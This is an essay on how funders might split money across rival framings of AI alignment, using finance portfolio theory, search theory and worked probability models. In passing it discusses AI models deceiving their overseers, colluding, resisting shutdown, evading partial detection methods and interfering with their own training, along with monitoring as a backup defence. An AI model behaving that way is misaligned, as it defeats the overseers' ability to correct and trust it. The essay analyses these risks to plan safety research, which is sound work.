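# Portfolio and Hedging Arguments for Funding Rival Framings of AI Alignment

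## The idea of a portfolio of alignment framings

A portfolio approach to AI alignment means funding several research programmes that rest on conflicting views of what the alignment problem is, because nobody yet knows which view is right. In *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Lau, Irving and colleagues (2026) define alignment as ensuring that AI systems do what humans want. They concede that this leaves open which humans, on which topics, and what "want" means. A commenter on the essay objected to the definition, arguing that parents do not raise a child to do their bidding for life and that it may be more useful to think of alignment as a good relationship between humans and AIs.

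Researchers who accept the short definition still disagree about what makes alignment hard, so they do different work. Someone who expects an AI to behave like a clever adversary runs different experiments from someone who expects it to behave like a student who sometimes learns the wrong lesson. A foundation or government with a fixed budget has to choose among these programmes, or fund several, long before the dispute is settled.

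### Framings and agendas

A framing is a way of dividing the alignment problem into parts, together with the assumptions that justify the division. For instance, Taylor and colleagues (2016) divide it into value specification and error tolerance, terms they take from Soares and Fallenstein (2014). Value specification is research that makes it easier to express the intended goal as an objective function, the formula a system tries to score well on. Error tolerance is research on systems that avoid large side effects even when the formula is somewhat wrong. This division makes sense if somebody writes a formula and the system then pursues it. A researcher who thinks that systems pick up their goals during training, in a form nobody wrote down, would divide the problem differently and study which training conditions produce which goals.

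Alignment research is also split between theory from first principles and experiments on current models. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, so they favour safety measures that engineers can add quickly to today's training methods. They also assume that capabilities will not leap far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them, which lets them test their measures as models improve and put off planning for arbitrarily capable systems. They grant that some other approaches might offer firmer theoretical guarantees, but say it is unclear that those would be ready in time.

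Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, leans toward theory instead, on the view that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". The founders write in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that superintelligence might arrive within the next few years. But they argue that AI systems can now make real progress on theory themselves, and that theoretical work offers more ways to check whether an automated researcher is right. Resolution and Google DeepMind therefore disagree less about the date than about whether theory can be finished by then.

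An agenda is a concrete research programme pursued within a framing. In the agenda called inoculation prompting, for example, researchers prompt a model to misbehave mildly during training so that mild misbehaviour does not later spread into bad behaviour in general. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a catalogue of the field, lists many assumptions behind this agenda, including that large language models might scale to artificial general intelligence (AGI), that development goes fairly smoothly, that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that alignment is a superficial feature of a model. Nearly all of these assumptions are part of a general picture of how AI will develop, and someone who rejects that picture has reason to doubt every agenda that depends on it.

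Funders support framings only indirectly, by funding agendas, so a funder could support two dozen agendas and still know little about how many framings the money covers. The same *Shallow Review* lists the core problems of what it calls the "orthodox" view of alignment and matches agendas to each. It lists 24 agendas under the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, and 6 under the problem that a goal-directed system has reasons to resist shutdown or modification.

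Two framings are rivals when much of the work done under one is misdirected if the other's assumptions are true. It is also easy to mistake parts of a single plan for rivals. Shah and colleagues, for example, propose two lines of defence against a misaligned model. Better oversight and training should produce a model with the right goals, and if that fails, monitoring and access controls should stop the model from doing serious harm. Funding both is sensible because the monitoring is a backup for the training. But both belong to a plan that depends on gradual progress in capabilities, and a sudden leap could defeat both.

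### Adversaria and Basinland

The clearest recent example of such a pair comes from an October 2025 keynote talk by Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Edmund Lau wrote most of the published version. They borrow their approach from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds we might be living in, depending on which unproven conjectures about hard problems are true. In "Algorithmica", computers can efficiently solve any problem whose answers are easy to check, and cryptography is impossible. In "Cryptomania", two strangers can agree on a secret over a public line. The other three lie in between. Impagliazzo showed, without trying to pick a world, that a sensible research strategy differs from one to another and that a few open questions separate them.

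In Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Training and deployment put systems under pressure to perform, and capable systems respond by finding and exploiting any gap between what people specified and what they meant. A safety method has to work even in the worst case, because a single weakness may be fatal. Lau and colleagues think this world calls for more time, a much deeper science of intelligence, and restricted, coordinated deployment under strong information security.

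Basinland takes its name from the "basin of attraction", a region from which a process keeps moving towards the same end point, as water anywhere in a valley runs to the bottom. Alignment is still hard in Basinland, but no adversary is working against the developers. If they get a model close enough to a good basin, automated methods and other AI systems can pull it the rest of the way. The work is to learn what distinguishes good basins from bad ones, build tools that steer training towards the good ones, and combine partial solutions into a working whole. Monitoring still matters because Basinland is, in the words of Lau and colleagues, "not safe, only non-adversarial".

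The value of a partial success depends on which framing is right. In Basinland, a method that catches most of a model's deceptive answers is a useful component, and another method may catch some of what it misses. In Adversaria, a capable model finds deceptive answers that the method misses, while the developers feel safer than they are. Lau and colleagues call partial solutions dangerous in that world. A funder who backs the wrong framing might therefore make matters worse, whereas a shareholder whose company fails loses only the stake.

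Some work is useful in both worlds. Lau and colleagues give the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which could inform worst-case defences and help describe basins. They also include evaluations designed to show which world we are in. These are attractive grants for an undecided funder, though work that is useful in both worlds may not be sufficient in either.

Adversaria and Basinland are extremes, and the truth may lie between them. According to the talk's summary, how people train and deploy AI may also determine which world they end up in. AISI responded to this uncertainty with the Alignment Project, a £30 million fund that spreads its grants over what Lau and colleagues call "many disparate bets" in different fields. They see a real chance that none of these bets will work out, but argue that solid evidence of alignment being fundamentally hard would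 itself be useful to governments and to anyone deciding whether to deploy a system.

### Diversification and hedging in finance

Talk of portfolios and bets comes from investing. In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) used expected value and variance to work out what an investor gains by splitting money between securities. The expected value of an investment is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The variance is the average squared distance of those results from the expected value, and it measures how widely they scatter.

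Suppose an investor has $100 to divide between two shares. After a year, $100 in share A will be worth either $130 or $90, with equal chances, and $100 in share B will be worth either $126 or $86, also with equal chances. The expected value is $110 for A and $106 for B. Each outcome is $20 from its share's expected value, so both shares have a variance of 20² = 400. An investor who cares only about expected value buys only A. Splitting the money evenly lowers the expected value by $2, and how much it reduces the variance depends on how closely the two shares move together.

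| Choice | Possible results | Expected value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in A | $130 or $90 | $110 | 400 |
| Even split, A and B always rise and fall together | $128 or $88 | $108 | 400 |
| Even split, A and B independent | $128 (one chance in four), $108 (one in two), $88 (one in four) | $108 | 200 |
| Even split, one always rises when the other falls | $108 for certain | $108 | 0 |

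The general formula, for a fraction *x* of the money in A and the rest in B, is

V = x²σ_A² + (1 − x)²σ_B² + 2x(1 − x)ρσ_Aσ_B

where σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance (20 for both shares). The correlation ρ runs from 1, for shares that always move together, to −1, for shares that always move in opposite directions. With an even split the formula shrinks to 200(1 + ρ), which gives the last three variances in the table.

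Markowitz called a portfolio efficient if no other offers a higher expected return at the same variance or a lower variance at the same return. When A and B are independent, the efficient portfolios range from an even split to everything in A. Putting more than half the money into B lowers the return and raises the variance compared with an even split, so no investor who likes returns and dislikes variance would do it. The choice among efficient portfolios depends on how much risk the investor will accept, and a more cautious investor will split the money more evenly.

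Diversification means spreading money over several bets, and the second row of the table shows a case where it achieves nothing. Markowitz observed that a portfolio of sixty railway securities is less well diversified than one of the same size that also includes utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. A funder who backs many agendas that all presuppose one framing has the same problem.

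A hedge is more deliberate. Baur and Lucey (2006), in *Is Gold a Hedge or a Safe Haven?*, define a hedge as an asset that is uncorrelated or negatively correlated with another on average, and a safe haven as an asset that meets this condition when the other suffers severe losses. In research funding, it is useful to define a hedge more narrowly, as a bet chosen because it succeeds where another fails (see the last row of the table). Funding Adversaria-style security work hedges a programme built on Basinland if the security work succeeds in the world where there are no good basins to find.

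One weakness of the analogy is that Markowitz's rule for choosing portfolios assumes an investor who dislikes variance, and a charitable funder may not dislike it. He rejected the rule of maximising expected return alone because under that rule a diversified portfolio is never better than every undiversified one.

### Krakovna's argument for covering assumptions

*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) is an early systematic statement of the portfolio argument. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, writes that safety research is speculative because nobody knows the design or objectives of the systems it is meant for. If teams work from different assumptions, some of the research may turn out to be useless, but it becomes more likely that at least some of the assumptions will be right.

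*How much Diversity of AGI-Risk Organizations is Optimal?* (2015), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, had already made a similar argument. It warned that the whole field might be relying on a false assumption, most worryingly one that no prominent person questions. The post draws an analogy to Xanadu, the leading project to build worldwide hypertext in the 1980s, whose developers took it for granted that the software had to make money. The blogger admits that this was probably not the main reason Xanadu accomplished little. Krakovna added a way of sorting research by its assumptions, so that a funder could look for gaps.

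The assumption she discusses most is how closely future AI will resemble current systems. Researchers who expect a close resemblance test current systems, because they expect future systems trained by reward to game it in cleverer versions of the ways today's systems do. Those who don't derive safety properties from first principles or look for alternative designs. *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), a blog post from the month before, describes a related divide. Its author had the impression that most machine-learning researchers thought AGI was too far off for useful work on its risks, while another camp thought it might come soon from systems similar to existing ones.

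Krakovna's remaining distinctions concern promising ways to attack a safety problem:

- Level of abstraction. A designer could list ethical constraints explicitly, or give the system a procedure for working out what people value. She suggests mixing them, with direct rules for obvious and stable preferences such as breathable air, and abstract methods for contested ideas such as fairness.
- Specification or learning. Researchers can define a concept directly, as in a proposal that measured an AI's impact by breaking the world down into about 20 billion variables, or have the system learn it from human feedback, as in an experiment that taught a system to do a backflip. She doubts that direct definition will work alone but thinks it can clarify what the learning is supposed to approximate.
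- Modularity. A general AI might be one unified agent or an assembly of separately trained parts, in which some parts check others.

From this she draws up a list of neglected assumptions, including modular systems, less popular learning algorithms, and a moderate resemblance between current and future AI. Her most important claim for a funder is that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps to cover the space of reasonable assumptions. Her example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for theoretical work on unified agents. She calls its research "somewhat controversial" but considers it quite useful, because it relies on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

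She was right about at least one of the gaps she listed. She had noted that Eric Drexler was doing most of the work on modular AI and that his recent work was not public. Two years later, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) set out a full rival to the usual picture from earlier studies, which had imagined superintelligence as a single rational agent with a goal. Drexler started from how people develop AI systems and described general intelligence as a collection of services.

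Coverage is an incomplete rule for spending money, though. An assumption may be neglected because it is unfashionable or because most people who examined it concluded that it was false, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. The rule relies on the word "reasonable" to exclude the second kind, but Krakovna gives no test for it. She also doesn't say how large a grant an uncovered assumption deserves, or how much stronger work on a crowded assumption must be to get the money instead. A funder who took the rule literally would pay for one team per assumption and treat likely and unlikely assumptions the same.

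These gaps matter more as the sums grow. In July 2026 the philanthropy Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, of which $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026). The grant might be a concentrated bet on one framing, or it might fill a hole left by years of spending on experiments. A funder can only tell by looking at everything else the money could have supported. Any funder has to decide how to divide a limited budget among framings that cannot all be right, and whether some should get nothing, knowing that the money will run out before the answer is known.

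## Why a risk-neutral funder may still diversify

In 2022 some AI safety researchers argued that their field should never put all its resources into the approach with the highest expected value, because if that approach fails, the field has nothing else. They took the idea from the study of complex systems, which have many interacting parts, and compared the field to an investor with a portfolio. They allowed that a single researcher may do best to specialise. But if each researcher picks the approach that looks most promising, and most of them agree on which one that is, the field makes a single bet without anyone having decided to. They thought this had already happened once, with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

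They recommended a few large bets and many small ones, but didn't think every idea deserves money. Part of their case, which had little to do with portfolios, was that safety may depend on several factors multiplied together, such as how good a method is, what it costs, and whether the lab that builds the first dangerous system takes safety seriously. If any factor is zero, so is the product. This is a good reason to fund complementary parts of one plan, such as the training and monitoring in Google DeepMind's. It is a much weaker reason to fund rival framings, since a funder who backs both Adversaria and Basinland already expects much of the money to go to work that doesn't help.

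A commenter on this argument thought the comparison with investing was a mistake. Investors pay to reduce variance, whereas people who work on AI safety want only the lowest possible probability of catastrophe. The commenter would instead consider what each researcher is good at, whether each additional researcher in an area adds more or less than the last, and what the work would teach everyone else. On balance the commenter favoured a diverse portfolio, mainly for what it would teach, but didn't find the case obvious.

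The commenter is right that dislike of risk can't justify the spread. A risk-neutral funder cares only about the expected result, not about how widely results may vary. If the only possible results are success and catastrophe, a cautious funder would make the same choice. Anyone who prefers success should prefer a plan with a 59% chance of it to a plan with a 52% chance, because there is no middling result to settle for. Low variance can even be a bad sign, since a plan to spend nothing has zero variance only because it is certain to fail.

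Donors to ordinary charities face a similar question. *Philanthropic diversification*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats an argument that the economist Steven Landsburg made in 1997. A donor who believes that their first dollar will do the most good at a certain charity should give the rest of their money there too. The argument works if the earlier dollars barely change the charity's needs, as when someone gives $100 to a large organisation. It fails, as the overview acknowledges, when the gift is very large or the charity very small, because the first dollars fund the charity's most useful projects and later dollars go to less useful ones.

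Tomasik (2013) draws the line in the same place. He advises donors to large charities that can easily expand to be roughly risk-neutral and not to diversify. He advises donors to small start-up charities to be risk-averse and diversify, because such charities soon have less use for extra money and because a donor learns something by backing several. He also thinks that people carry the caution of their personal finances over into their giving, so they want to be sure of having some impact and care too little about how much. But his advice treats diversifying as a form of risk aversion, when both of his reasons for spreading money over small charities are also good reasons for a risk-neutral donor to do so.

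Most alignment agendas are closer to start-ups than to large charities, so it matters how quickly the returns fall off.

### A model with three framings

Take three framings, A, B and C, and suppose that exactly one of them is right. The funder gives A a 60% chance of being the right one, B 30% and C 10%. Money spent on a wrong framing achieves nothing. Money spent on the right one solves the problem with probability

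1 − exp(−x/k)

where x is the amount spent and k is $50 million. All these numbers are stipulations for illustration, and nobody has measured any of them.

The constant k measures how expensive progress is. Spending $50 million on the right framing gives a 63% chance of success. Each additional $35 million or so halves the remaining chance of failure, from 100% to 50%, then to 25%, and so on. Spending therefore has diminishing returns, since each dollar adds less to the chance of success than the one before.

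If p_i is the probability that framing i is right and x_i is the money it receives, the overall chance of success is the sum, over the three framings, of

p_i × (1 − exp(−x_i/k))

The best split depends on what the next dollar would add in each place. In framing i it adds (p_i/k) × exp(−x_i/k). If the next dollar adds more in A than in B, the funder should move money from B to A, and should go on moving it until the two are equal or B has none left. So wherever two framings i and j both receive money,

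p_i × exp(−x_i/k) = p_j × exp(−x_j/k)

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

x_i − x_j = k ln(p_i/p_j)

The difference between two framings' budgets therefore depends on the ratio of their probabilities. A is twice as likely as B, so it receives $50 million × ln 2, or about $35 million, more than B. B is three times as likely as C, so if C receives any funding, B receives about $55 million more than C.

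The first million spent on A adds about 1.2 percentage points to the chance of success, compared with 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. The funder therefore gives everything to A until A has about $35 million, when another million would also add only 0.6 points. After that, the funder splits new money equally between A and B. C gets funding only once another million in either A or B would add no more than 0.2 points, which happens when A has about $90 million and B about $55 million, a total of roughly $145 million.

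| Budget | Best split between A, B and C ($M, rounded) | Success with the best split | Success with everything on A | Success with equal thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30M | 30 / 0 / 0 | 27.1% | 27.1% | 18.1% |
| $100M | 67 / 33 / 0 | 58.8% | 51.9% | 48.7% |
| $200M | 108 / 73 / 18 | 79.3% | 58.9% | 73.6% |
| $400M | 175 / 140 / 85 | 94.5% | 60.0% | 93.1% |

With a budget of $100 million, moving $33 million from A to B lowers the chance of success from 86% to 74% if A is right, and raises it from zero to 48% if B is right. Since A has a 60% probability of being right and B has 30%, the move raises the overall chance of success by about 7 points. Diversifying is therefore the better choice even for a risk-neutral funder, because the last $33 million would have done little for A, which already had $67 million.

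The gain from hedging also grows with the budget. It is zero at $30 million, about 7 points at $100 million, 20 at $200 million and almost 35 at $400 million. A funder who backs only A can never do better than 60%, the chance that A is right, and already reaches 59% with $200 million. Doubling the budget to $400 million therefore adds only about one point for that funder, compared with about 15 points for a funder who hedges.

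Good judgment about the odds also matters less as the budget grows. The $35 million gap between A and B stays the same at any budget, so it shrinks as a share of the total. With $400 million, a funder who ignores the probabilities and splits the money into equal thirds succeeds 93.1% of the time, barely less often than with the best split. With $30 million, an equal split makes success a third less likely than the best split does.

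The example also shows that pursuing Krakovna's aim of having at least some researchers be right can lower the chance of success. Splitting $100 million equally among the three framings guarantees that somebody is working on the right one, but it succeeds 48.7% of the time, compared with 51.9% for spending everything on A. Covering every framing is therefore a poor goal for a funder who doesn't have enough money to fund each one adequately.

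C gets nothing at $100 million but would get a share of a larger budget, so the zero doesn't show that C isn't worth funding. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) has a similar result about how a company should divide a budget for new ideas among several programmes of A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users. Unlike rival framings, these programmes can all succeed at once. But each has diminishing returns, so the best plan won't usually put everything into one. For three programmes the best split is 30, 20 and 0, and the zero could change if the third programme had a much larger pool of users to test on, or if the company had different expectations of its ideas.

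The model also shows how individual researchers can specialise, as the 2022 argument allowed, while the field stays diversified. At the best split, the next million adds about 0.3 points in either A or B, so a researcher who could join either should go where their own talents count for more.

### The same problem in naval search

The calculation dates from the Second World War, when a US Navy research group studied how to find hostile submarines with a limited number of searchers. Each framing in the model corresponds to a patch of sea, p_i is the chance that the submarine is in that patch, and the exponential formula gives the chance of detecting it if it is there. A confidential report covered how to distribute the search effort, and Koopman (1957) later set out the theory in a public journal.

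Hong (2026) shows in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* that a searcher with two patches should put everything into the likelier one until the effort there reaches ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the target is in that patch, and should divide any further effort equally. Setting C aside, A is right with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. If one unit of effort is $50 million, the formula gives the split of $67 million for A and $33 million for B.

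Hong calls a plan uniformly optimal if it gives the highest chance of detection at every moment of the search. This helps a funder who doesn't know how much money will arrive. In the table, no framing's allocation shrinks as the budget grows, so the funder can spend the first $35 million on A and start on B when more comes in, without taking back any grants.

These chances of success are the funder's own estimates, however, and Hong's main concern is how far such estimates can be from the truth. The 58.8% in the example averages over the funder's beliefs. The true chance is 74% if A is right, 48% if B is right and zero if C is right. In one of Hong's examples, translated into these terms, a planner puts $85 million into A and $15 million into B. The estimated chance of success is then 56.9%, slightly worse than for the best split, but if A is right this split does better, with a true chance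 of 82%.

The planner with $85 million in A was not necessarily wiser. Hong shows that the only plan sure to maximise the true chance puts everything on the correct location, and nobody can draw up that plan without already knowing where the target is. So the $33 million spent on B may have been a sound decision even if A turns out to be right and the money looks wasted.

Hong also proves that the true chance of detection under the uniformly optimal plan approaches 100% as effort grows without limit, even when the planner's probabilities are poor. This holds if enough effort in the right place is sure to find the target and the planner treated the true location as possible. The result gives no assurance to a funder who assigns the right framing a probability of zero or who has a small budget.

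### Other assumptions about returns

The analogy with search is weakest for the constant k. Hong assumes that searchers have derived the detection formula from physical laws or estimated it reliably by repeated testing. For example, a navy can drop a dummy target in a known place and count how often its sensors find it. In alignment research, k is as much a guess as the probabilities, because nobody can run the research a hundred times and count how often it finds a solution.

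The best split depends heavily on the guess about k. Suppose the funder has $100 million and the same beliefs about A, B and C, but thinks progress costs three times as much, so that k is $150 million. B should then receive nothing until A has about $104 million, so the whole budget goes to A. If k is only $20 million, the best split is about $50 million for A, $36 million for B and $14 million for C. Two funders could therefore agree about which framing is likely to be right and still disagree about whether to hedge, because they disagree about how much progress costs. For this purpose, a budget is large if it is large compared with k.

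The framings could also differ in how expensive they are. Hong gives an example with two equally likely locations, in one of which each unit of effort goes twice as far. For the funder, this means k is $25 million for a cheap framing and $50 million for an expensive one. The cheap framing receives the first $17 million, but the two receive equal amounts when the total reaches about $69 million. With $200 million, the expensive framing receives $122 million and the cheap one $78 million, because by then the cheap one has little left to gain. Putting more money where progress is easiest is therefore good advice only for a small funder.

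Researchers' particular talents, which the commenter stressed, enter the model through k. A funder can quickly move money from A to B, but it can't turn a specialist in A into a specialist in B. If few people are good at B, k is high there, and it may rise further as the funder hires people less suited to the work. That favours A at first. But A also runs short of suitable people, which adds another source of diminishing returns and gives the funder another reason to spread its funding.

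The exponential curve may have the wrong shape, because it assumes that every dollar has the same small chance of finding the solution, whatever came before. That assumption fits searchers who sweep the sea at random fairly well, and it might also fit a crowd of independent teams that each try their own idea. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, judged the formula fairly realistic for many military uses but saw definite drawbacks in others, and extended the theory to cover other curves. With these other curves, the main lesson still holds as long as each dollar adds less than the one before, but the exact thresholds, like $35 million and $145 million, change.

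If returns rise with spending, diversifying may no longer be the best choice. The commenter expected returns to rise at first, because research is very hard when nobody else works in the same area, and to fall later. AI safety is small compared with machine learning as a whole, so the commenter couldn't tell when the fall would begin. The commenter also raised the possibility that alignment work reduces the risk only once it is fully mature. In that case, the funder might do best to put everything into the path most likely to lead to AGI.

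With the same probabilities and a budget of $100 million, changing only the shape of the curve can reverse the ranking of the plans. In the table below, x is again the amount spent on the right framing, in millions of dollars.

| Chance of success if the framing is right | Everything on A | Two-thirds on A, one-third on B | Equal thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns: 1 − exp(−x/50) | 51.9% | 58.8% | 48.7% |
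| Constant returns: x/100 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Increasing returns: (x/100)² | 60.0% | 30.0% | 11.1% |

With constant returns, Landsburg's argument is correct and the funder should back only A. Hedging is even worse with increasing returns, where giving a third of the money to B halves the chance of success.

The commenter's first guess, that returns rise and then fall, lies between these cases, because early increasing returns delay hedging but a big enough budget still makes it worthwhile. Suppose that the right framing needs two separate results, and that each arrives with the original probability, 1 − exp(−x/50), so that the chance of getting both is the square of that. The return on each extra dollar then rises over the first $35 million and falls afterwards. The best plan puts everything on A until the budget reaches about $133 million, then switches to about $96 million for A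 and $37 million for B, so B never gets a small grant. By $400 million the funder should back all three framings, which succeeds about 90% of the time, against 60% for A alone.

Returns that rise at first also make the best plan harder to find. *The Theory of Search*, a separate paper from Koopman's, treats the allocation of effort as a convex programming problem. In such problems, a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan. This no longer holds when returns rise at first. In the example of the two results, putting all $200 million into A gives a 58% chance, while a split of $120 million and $80 million gives 69%. Yet moving just $1 million from A to B slightly lowers the chance. A funder who tried B with a token grant would see nothing in its favor and might never discover the better plan. A funder may also need to take money back, because one who had put the first $130 million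 into A would have too much there once the budget reached $200 million. Start-up costs have much the same effect.

Which curve applies may depend on the framing. In Basinland, partial solutions add up, and early work plausibly catches the easy failures, leaving less for later work to do. In Adversaria, a method that fails in the worst case may be useless, so returns might stay close to zero until the work is nearly complete. If so, a funder should make either a large grant for Adversaria work or none, but can spread smaller sums across Basinland work.

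The model also oversimplifies by treating framings as separate. Two framings may overlap, so that both grants pay for some of the same progress. Money spent on a wrong framing may also do harm by creating the false confidence that Lau and colleagues warn of. In the $100 million example, if A is right and B's work is useless but harmless, the hedged plan succeeds 74% of the time. The hedge still beats putting everything on A unless false confidence from B's work lowers that figure below about 62%.

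## Checking whether the bets fail together

The example with framings A, B and C assumes that exactly one of them is right. This assumption favors hedging the most, because B is then right only when the money spent on A is wasted. If A and B are instead independent, both can be right or both wrong. A still has a 60% chance of being right and B 30%, and the funder still gives $67 million to A and $33 million to B. The chance of success falls from 58.8% to 52.4%, barely above the 51.9% for spending everything on A. If B can be right only when A is also right, the same split succeeds just 48.1% of the time, and the funder would do better to spend everything on A.

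The value of a second bet depends on how often it fails in the same circumstances as the first, so a funder needs to know this as well as how likely each framing is to be right.

### The arithmetic of two bets

Suppose a funder backs two agendas, each with a chance p of solving the problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 2p minus the chance that both do, because adding the two chances double-counts the cases where both succeed.

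To bring in the correlation ρ, score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The variance of each agenda's score is p(1 − p), and the correlation is

ρ = (chance that both succeed − p²) / (p(1 − p))

where p² is how often both would succeed if they were independent. Rearranging, both succeed with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), so the chance that at least one succeeds is

2p − p² − ρp(1 − p)

The table uses p = 0.3, again a stipulated number.

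| How the two agendas are related | ρ | Both succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| They exclude each other | −0.43 | 0% | 60% |
| Independent | 0 | 9% | 51% |
| Partly correlated | 0.5 | 19.5% | 40.5% |
| Identical | 1 | 30% | 30% |

The correlation can't go below −0.43 here, because at that point the two agendas already never succeed together.

The expected number of successes is 0.6 in every row, which helps settle whether charitable funders should care about correlation. *Uncorrelated Bets*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says they should, because investment returns compound and an investor who loses everything once has nothing left to invest. A commenter replied that the good done by most charities can't be reinvested, so correlated bets are not bad in themselves and funders should pick the bets with the highest expected value. The reply is correct for grants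 whose results add up, like malaria nets in two different countries. But if two agendas solve the same problem, the second solution adds little to the first. Correlation then lowers the expected value, so even a risk-neutral funder should pay to avoid it.

A funder can also calculate how much chance of success to give up for independence. An independent second agenda with only a 15% chance of success brings the chance that at least one succeeds to 40.5%, the same as a 30% agenda whose correlation with the first is 0.5, so in this case independence makes up for halving the second agenda's chance of success.

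*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail at once one time in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten will fail at once 10% of the time, which is worse than a single technique that fails 1% of the time. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones whose weaknesses are common.

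### From assumptions to odds

Nobody can measure ρ for two alignment agendas, just as nobody can measure k, but a funder can estimate it indirectly:

1. List what has to be true for each agenda to work.
2. Mark the assumptions that several agendas share.
3. Describe a few possible worlds in which the doubtful shared assumptions hold or fail, give each world a probability, and estimate each agenda's chance of success in each world.

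Dung and Mai did most of the first two steps for seven techniques. They asked which of seven general conditions would make each technique fail. The table below restates their findings for five of the techniques as assumptions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

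| Does the agenda need this to be true? | RLHF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will accept a large cost for safety | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Capabilities won't become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Models won't become strongly deceptive early in training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
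| AI systems won't collude | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Training on a narrow bad task won't cause general misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judging work is much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Weak-to-strong generalisation depends on every assumption that RLHF does, so a funder who backs both gains little protection. Debate and representation engineering share only the last assumption. These judgements are rough, and Dung and Mai call them highly exploratory. They also contradict themselves on a sixth technique, iterated amplification. They list deception and collusion as weaknesses in the text, but mark it as having neither in their table.

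Counting shared assumptions can mislead, because an assumption that is almost certainly true adds little risk of joint failure, however many agendas share it. Suppose debate and representation engineering each have a 60% chance of success if good behaviour carries over to new situations and no chance if it doesn't, and the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. Each agenda then has a 30% chance overall, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 42%. If the funder were 95% sure that good behaviour carries over, and each agenda still had a 30% chance overall, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 50.5%, close to the 51% for fully independent agendas. A funder should therefore focus on the shared assumptions that are most in doubt.

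Funding more agendas that rest on the same doubtful assumption doesn't reduce the risk that the assumption is false. With ten agendas like these two, the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 50%, because all ten fail if good behaviour doesn't carry over. With ten independent agendas, each with the same 30% chance of success, it would be 97%.

Scientist AI doesn't depend on that assumption. If its success is independent of debate's, it complements debate better than representation engineering does, as long as its chance of success is above about 17%. Its chance may be lower than that, because Dung and Mai expect a system trained this way to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies strong reasons not to use it. They suggest that a publicly funded project might be better placed to accept that disadvantage.

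Working through possible worlds is also safer than estimating ρ pair by pair. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper on using AI agents to do alignment research, that a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. For example, three agendas might each have even odds of success, with the third succeeding only when exactly one of the first two does. Any two of them are independent, yet all three fail a quarter of the time, twice as often as three fully independent agendas would.

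### Where the correlation comes from

Agendas with different names and techniques can rest on the same premise about future AI. Steering, for example, adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives it the same list of about a dozen assumptions, word for word, as inoculation prompting. If models turn out to be good at deception without practice, that would undermine both agendas. The two bets aren't identical, since either could fail for its own technical reasons, but a funder who backs ten agendas from this family can't get the 97% from ten independent grants.

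The matching lists are weaker evidence than they look, though. Arb Research, which compiled the review, wrote one general rationale for the whole family and spent only about two hours on each entry. One reader reported that an entry cited papers that don't exist. The funder should treat the lists as a reason to ask applicants what they assume, and shouldn't fill in the table without asking.

Agendas that address the same problem can also be separate bets. The *Shallow Review* counts 29 agendas that address the danger of a model's goals going wrong in new situations, and none that address the possibility that the plans needed to prevent a catastrophe are too complex to understand. A funder can't tell from the count whether the 29 are similar enough to fail together or approach the problem from incompatible starting points.

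This check is easiest when researchers have already written down their premises. Shah and colleagues list their background assumptions and what their approach takes from each. For instance, they see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at the human level, so they use AI systems to help with oversight rather than relying purely on human overseers. Their plan therefore depends less on human ability, but more on the AI overseers not having the same blind spots as the systems they check.

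Some evidence suggests that the bets would fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models that both miss a multiple-choice question choose the same wrong answer. Agreement is substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so not all of this agreement comes from a shared flaw. Still, a funder can't count on different developers' models to make independent mistakes, and the problem may grow as models improve.

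Shared models matter more as AI agents do more of the research. Two rival agendas that use the same agents could inherit the same error, even if their human leaders disagree. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model is safe. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, they provide much less reassurance than ten independent papers would. The correlation can also change suddenly. Once a model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out fails at once.

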